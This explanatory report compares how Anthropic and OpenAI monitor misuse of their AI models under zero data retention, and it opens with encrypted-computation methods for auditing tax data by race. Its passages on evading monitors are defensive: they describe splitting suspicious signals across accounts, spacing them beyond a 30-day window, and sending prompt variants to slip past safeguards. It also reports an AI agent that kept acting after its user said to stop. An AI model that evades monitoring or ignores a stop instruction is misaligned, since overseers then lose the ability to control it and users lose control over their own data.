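The tax study used separate custody. Treasury economists did the steps that required names and gave the other researchers anonymized results. The match with voter records was firewalled from the main analysis and left out voting history and party. In the EU, Article 4a's ban on access by other parties could make it difficult for an organization to have an outside body hold the data. A separate team inside the organization would comply more easily.

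A voluntary survey respects people's choices, but its results can be misleading. Suppose the IRS audits 300 of 10,000 Black taxpayers, a rate of 3%. If half of the unaudited taxpayers answer a survey but only a quarter of the audited ones do, the survey will include 4,850 unaudited people and 75 audited ones, and the audit rate will appear to be about 1.5%. A survey is more useful as a check on estimates for the whole population, which is how the researchers used the voter records. Even then, the people who answer have to resemble those who don't.

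With encrypted computation, one body holds the data on race, a tax agency holds the data on audits, and neither shows its records to the other. One version works like this:

1. The first body encrypts a 1 for each Black taxpayer and a 0 for everyone else, and sends the encrypted values to the agency.
2. The agency can't read the values, but the encryption lets it add them together. It adds those of the people it audited.
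3. The agency disguises the encrypted total, so that nobody can work out which values went into it, and sends it back.
4. The first body decrypts the total, which is the number of Black taxpayers audited.

The two bodies need a shared way to identify taxpayers, and they have to withhold totals for very small groups, because a total for one person would reveal that person's race. The method also makes it hard to explore a surprising result. A count of audits by race would have revealed the gap, but somebody would have had to think of connecting it with birth records that don't name a father, and then set up another calculation. An analyst with separate custody of the full data could look for such connections directly.

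## Monitoring AI misuse when customer data is not kept

Companies that run large AI models watch for customers who use the models for fraud or hacking, and for agents that go beyond what their users asked. Both can be hard to recognize without the earlier conversation. But some customers, such as banks and hospitals, buy access on the condition that the company keeps none of their conversations.

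Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider's computers read a prompt, produce a reply and then discard both, though the customer may keep its own copy. ZDR is an exception for businesses the provider has approved. By default, OpenAI logs what other firms' software sends to its models and keeps the logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, according to its developer documentation. Under ZDR, those logs exclude the customer's content.

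In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether they could safely offer zero data retention (ZDR) with their most capable models. Both have since built systems in which the customer stores the conversations and software reads them.

### The dispute and where it stands

Before it changed its rules, Anthropic studied how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. It finished an internal report on this in spring 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

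The new rule took effect on 9 June and covered Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, which was limited to approved partners. The original version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* required the company to keep prompts and replies on every platform for at least 30 days, then delete them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping them longer. A business with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on in part of its account or stay with older models. Little changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

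Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that many businesses, including banks, health care providers and law firms, felt unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret reasoning problems, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the problems, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

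Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules. Anthropic nevertheless called retention "essential" for catching attacks that span many requests.

OpenAI didn't follow. On 19 August, it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering ZDR and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), software that looks for patterns across a customer's interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

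On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which the company had developed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to compromise, since PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of its revenue.

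Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR. For those customers, it gave up the history it had called essential a few weeks earlier. The added risk may be modest because the offer mainly covers a company's internal applications, whose users are usually its employees. Classifiers also still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer if someone misuses it.

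EFS reached its first customers in late November, according to *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026). *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a public beta. The default rule still applies, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 |
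|---|---|
| 30-day retention for Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | In force by default |
| ZDR with the three Fable models | Temporary, for eligible customers |
| EFS on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud | Public beta |
| EFS on Microsoft Foundry | Announced |
| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Available to approved customers who set up their own storage |

### Why a single exchange is weak evidence

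Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of misuse that emerges over time. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question could come from someone whose job is to protect the company.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Anthropic also worries about criminals who steal the login of a business customer's employee. Their requests may look like the employee's own until somebody compares them with the employee's usual activity.

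A numerical example shows how much difference the history can make. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 is misusing a model, and that the provider's software looks for ten independent signals, each of which doubles the odds of misuse. The odds after n signals are:

odds = (1 / 9,999) × 2ⁿ

One signal raises the probability that an account is misusing the model from 0.01% to 0.02%. All ten together multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the probability to about 9%. The estimates of taxpayers' race multiplied odds in the same way. The table applies this calculation to a million accounts, assuming that every misusing account shows all ten signals and that half of the other accounts show any given one.

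| Signals the software looks for | Accounts that show all of them | Misusing accounts among them | Share misusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 500,050 | 100 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 31,347 | 100 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1,076 | 100 | 9.3% |

If each of the ten signals appears in a different exchange and the provider discards every exchange after checking it, the software never gets past the second row, because it checks only one signal at a time.

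An attacker can also keep the signals apart on purpose. Someone who divides the work between two accounts might leave five signals on each, and each account then has only a 0.3% probability of misuse. For this reason, Anthropic wants to compare accounts as well as sessions. Someone who leaves one signal a week leaves at most five in any 30 days, so a 30-day retention limit also lets some slow attacks through.

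Even with all ten signals, 976 of the 1,076 accounts are innocent. If the provider closes them all automatically, it cuts off about ten innocent customers for every guilty one, and if a person checks the accounts first, that person has to read those innocent customers' conversations. Real signals would probably make this worse because they aren't independent. For example, a professional security tester might show all ten for the same legitimate reason.

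There is good evidence that some attacks are spread over many exchanges. Pogorelec cites Anthropic's September threat report, which documented an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. That case doesn't establish how many attacks would be missed by checking requests one at a time, and neither company gave a figure when it announced its new system.

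The same history also helps detect agents that misbehave without a malicious user. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop, as Summer Yue's e-mail agent did. A command to delete an e-mail looks normal unless the monitoring software can also read the earlier instruction not to.

### Keeping a score or a summary

A provider could try to keep a smaller record instead of the conversations. In the example, it would need only one number for each account, which it would double whenever a new signal appeared. It could then discard the exchange.

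Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behavior over time without remembering something. A running score is close to the least it could remember, but it has three weaknesses:

- The software has to recognize each signal at once. A question about remote access may be suspicious only because of an earlier question, whose text is gone.
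- If the provider learns of a new kind of attack in October, it can't search September's conversations for it.
- A reviewer who receives a score of 9% has nothing to check it against, so the oversight is blind.

Clio, an earlier Anthropic system introduced in 2024, studies how people use Claude by summarizing conversations in groups. According to Anthropic's help page, Clio extracts general patterns and leaves out private details. It reports a pattern only if that pattern covers more than a minimum number of people or customers, and Anthropic's employees can't read the underlying conversations.

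These aggregated summaries can show that a certain kind of fraud is becoming more common, which helps Anthropic decide what its safeguards should cover. Anthropic rules out using Clio in this way to analyze any individual or customer, so the summaries don't show who is responsible.

Rare misuse may not show up at all. Suppose the software reports only groups of at least 1,000 accounts. The 100 misusing accounts in the example are too few to form a group, so the software either omits them or merges them into a larger group, such as "software security". The minimum size that protects small groups of innocent people also hides small groups of attackers.

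### Three designs compared

The 30-day rule, EFS and PSP all let software read whole conversations. They differ in where the conversations are and who acts on an alert.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | EFS | ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic, or the cloud company that supplies the model | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer controls the storage |
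| What the software reads | Prompts and replies from the past 30 days | Prompts and replies in a rolling window | Prompts and replies in related interactions |
| What an alert contains | The flagged conversation | A "Safety Case" without prompts or replies | Full details for the customer, and a category and severity for OpenAI |
| Who reviews the alert | A small group of approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides whether to enforce its rules |
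| When deletion happens | After 30 days, or later for flagged data | Accounts differ | OpenAI keeps no content after answering, with the exceptions below |

In the full version of EFS, an alert comes about as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and the model's replies go into the customer's own storage, encrypted with the customer's key.
2. The customer gives the monitoring software access, and the software decrypts and reads the conversations.
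3. If the software finds a suspicious pattern across several requests, it writes a Safety Case.
4. The customer's security team collects the case and looks up the conversations in its own storage.

When a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a service that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic, and all the data stays within the cloud company's systems. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options that the customer has to turn on individually. Anthropic charges nothing for them, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage.

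Holding the encryption key does not give a customer complete secrecy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that even if no employee can read the conversations, the company's software still has to decrypt them to work. The customer can use the key to control which software has access, and can usually withdraw that access later. A fault in the monitoring software could still expose everything it reads.

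It is less clear how long the data is kept under EFS. The same comparison, written in the weeks around the September announcement, predicted that the 30-day requirement would remain, with the data on the customer's servers. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement mentions a rolling window but doesn't give its length. According to the comparison, when Anthropic stores the data itself, it can keep flagged content for up to two years.

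OpenAI's promise has exceptions. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its software flags and has people review them, even for customers with ZDR. Its documentation also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a specific customer for particular models, after written notice. OpenAI can then apply one of two other arrangements:

- **Private Retention with PSP.** OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own systems. Software reads the logs, but people don't unless the law requires it.
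- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag as a likely violation, and its staff may read it. The company can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

OpenAI has therefore kept the power to do for selected customers much of what Anthropic's June rule did for everyone using its most capable models. The companies' positions are closer than their August statements suggested, because both want someone to be able to read the conversation in a serious case.

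### The same alert under each design

Suppose someone uses a bank employee's login over three weeks to ask an AI model about weaknesses in the computer systems of a supplier to the bank. The monitoring software raises an alert.

Under the 30-day rule, an Anthropic reviewer can read the conversations and judge how serious they are. If the same pattern has triggered alerts at other companies, the reviewer can compare the conversations and may find that one attacker is behind them all. But the reviewer doesn't know whether the supplier agreed to a security test, or whether the employee was at work that week. The review also means that someone outside the bank reads its confidential material, though a log that reviewers can't alter records each access.

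Under EFS, the bank's own security team reads the conversations. It can call the supplier and ask the employee, who may have been on vacation while a thief used her login. The bank can therefore investigate this one case better than Anthropic can, but it can't see that the same thing happened at five other companies.

Anthropic may not learn which alerts were false. Its September announcement describes alerts going directly to customers and mentions no duty to report back. If customers don't tell Anthropic about false alerts, it can't work out what share of the alerts are correct, and it has less information for improving the software.

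Under PSP, the bank can investigate in the same way, and OpenAI learns the type and severity of the suspected activity. Six companies might each produce an alert labeled as serious hacking. OpenAI could notice the coincidence, but from the labels alone it couldn't determine whether the cases were connected or distinguish a thief from an authorized tester. If ten of every eleven alerts were false, as in the numerical example, and OpenAI acted on the label alone, it would mostly be enforcing its rules against innocent customers. Customers can appeal by sharing their conversations, but OpenAI sees that evidence only if they choose to share it.

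Having customers review their own alerts works well when the customer is the victim of a theft or has one dishonest employee. It works badly if the people who receive the alerts are misusing the model, or if the business is a front. Both companies restrict these arrangements to customers they consider eligible, which should keep out some front companies. An honest company may also hesitate to report a break-in that would embarrass it. PSP has an advantage in these cases because OpenAI receives a signal whether or not the customer cooperates.

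An attack that the software misses produces no alert under any of the designs. Finding it requires checking the original text, as with omissions in AI-written summaries. A customer with its own archive can read a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm, but OpenAI can't do this for a customer with ZDR.

Gogia argues that ZDR shifts the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. As he described it before EFS, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case to the customer. A large bank has a security team that can take this on, but a small clinic may have nobody who can tell a false alarm from a stolen login.

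### Why customers objected to retention

Storing proprietary data with the provider does not always violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, although Willing writes that it does. Detecting attacks can be a legitimate purpose under the GDPR, and HIPAA allows business associates to hold patient information. Anthropic offers the models for which it retains data in some configurations covered by a HIPAA agreement, and OpenAI allows certain services to process health information even when it retains the data.

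Practical burdens limit companies more than legal bans do. Businesses that Anthropic consulted said that letting another company store sensitive data may require them to notify all their customers, change their contracts and arrange audits. If a hospital has promised in a contract with a research partner that no outside firm will store the data, it can't use a model whose provider must store that data, even if HIPAA permits the storage.

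Human review raises a separate problem because many firms have to control who sees privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information and drug safety reports. Those rules may bar even a careful and honest reviewer at the provider from seeing them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of a security group for large US financial institutions worked with Anthropic for months to settle who would hold the data and the keys, what the software could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data.

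Customers also worry that they can't see the criteria used to flag conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* complains that neither company had disclosed exactly what it counts as a cyberattack or unsafe. Publishing the full criteria would help attackers avoid being flagged, but if they stay secret, a business can't predict which of its conversations someone else might read.

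When the provider retains conversations, it also puts many customers' data in one place, where a single theft could expose it all. Under EFS and PSP, a thief would have to break into each customer's storage separately, which limits the damage from any one theft. But some customers protect their data less well than a large AI company does, and a business that previously kept no copy of its prompts now has an archive to protect.

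Courts can demand stored data too. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers, because it had never kept their data. When the comparison appeared, neither company had said whether a court hearing a suit against the provider could demand logs stored on a customer's own servers.

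Willing separates retention from sovereignty, which concerns whose laws apply to the data and which governments can reach it. A provider can delete every prompt and still keep other records abroad. According to OpenAI's documentation, a customer can choose to have its content stored in Europe, but OpenAI may keep account details and usage statistics elsewhere. Those records contain no prompts or replies, but the study of routing logs found that even records without text can reveal what people ask about.

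Businesses do want some monitoring. Banks have long watched their own employees for fraud, and the companies that Anthropic consulted wanted help extending such monitoring to AI agents. They are also among the likely victims when somebody steals a login. The disagreement was mostly about who would hold the evidence and who would read it. The compromise left out individual subscribers. OpenAI's ZDR doesn't cover its consumer plans, and Anthropic offers EFS only to organizations, so a bank can keep its memos out of the provider's storage on terms that aren't available to someone asking ChatGPT about an illness.

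### Independent evaluation

As of early September 2026, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that nobody outside the company could check OpenAI's central claim that the system finds patterns across interactions without any employee reading them. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, which lets outsiders examine the design but doesn't test whether the system works.

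Outside evaluators may test PSP. OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. That scope is broad enough to include PSP.

Gogia considers the architecture workable and expects verification to be the hard part. An evaluator would have to verify the privacy claim and the detection claim separately, since software could keep customer data private and still fail to detect misuse. To check privacy, the evaluator could inspect the code and record everything the software sends out of the customer's storage.

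Testers could check detection by running harmless imitations of misuse through the accounts of consenting customers. They could put some imitations in a single request, spread others over several weeks, and divide the rest among different companies. Comparing the alerts with those from a classifier that reads one request at a time would measure how much the stored history adds. The imitations divided among companies would test the main weakness of leaving each customer with its own data. Testers would also need to include legitimate security work to measure how often the software flags innocent people.
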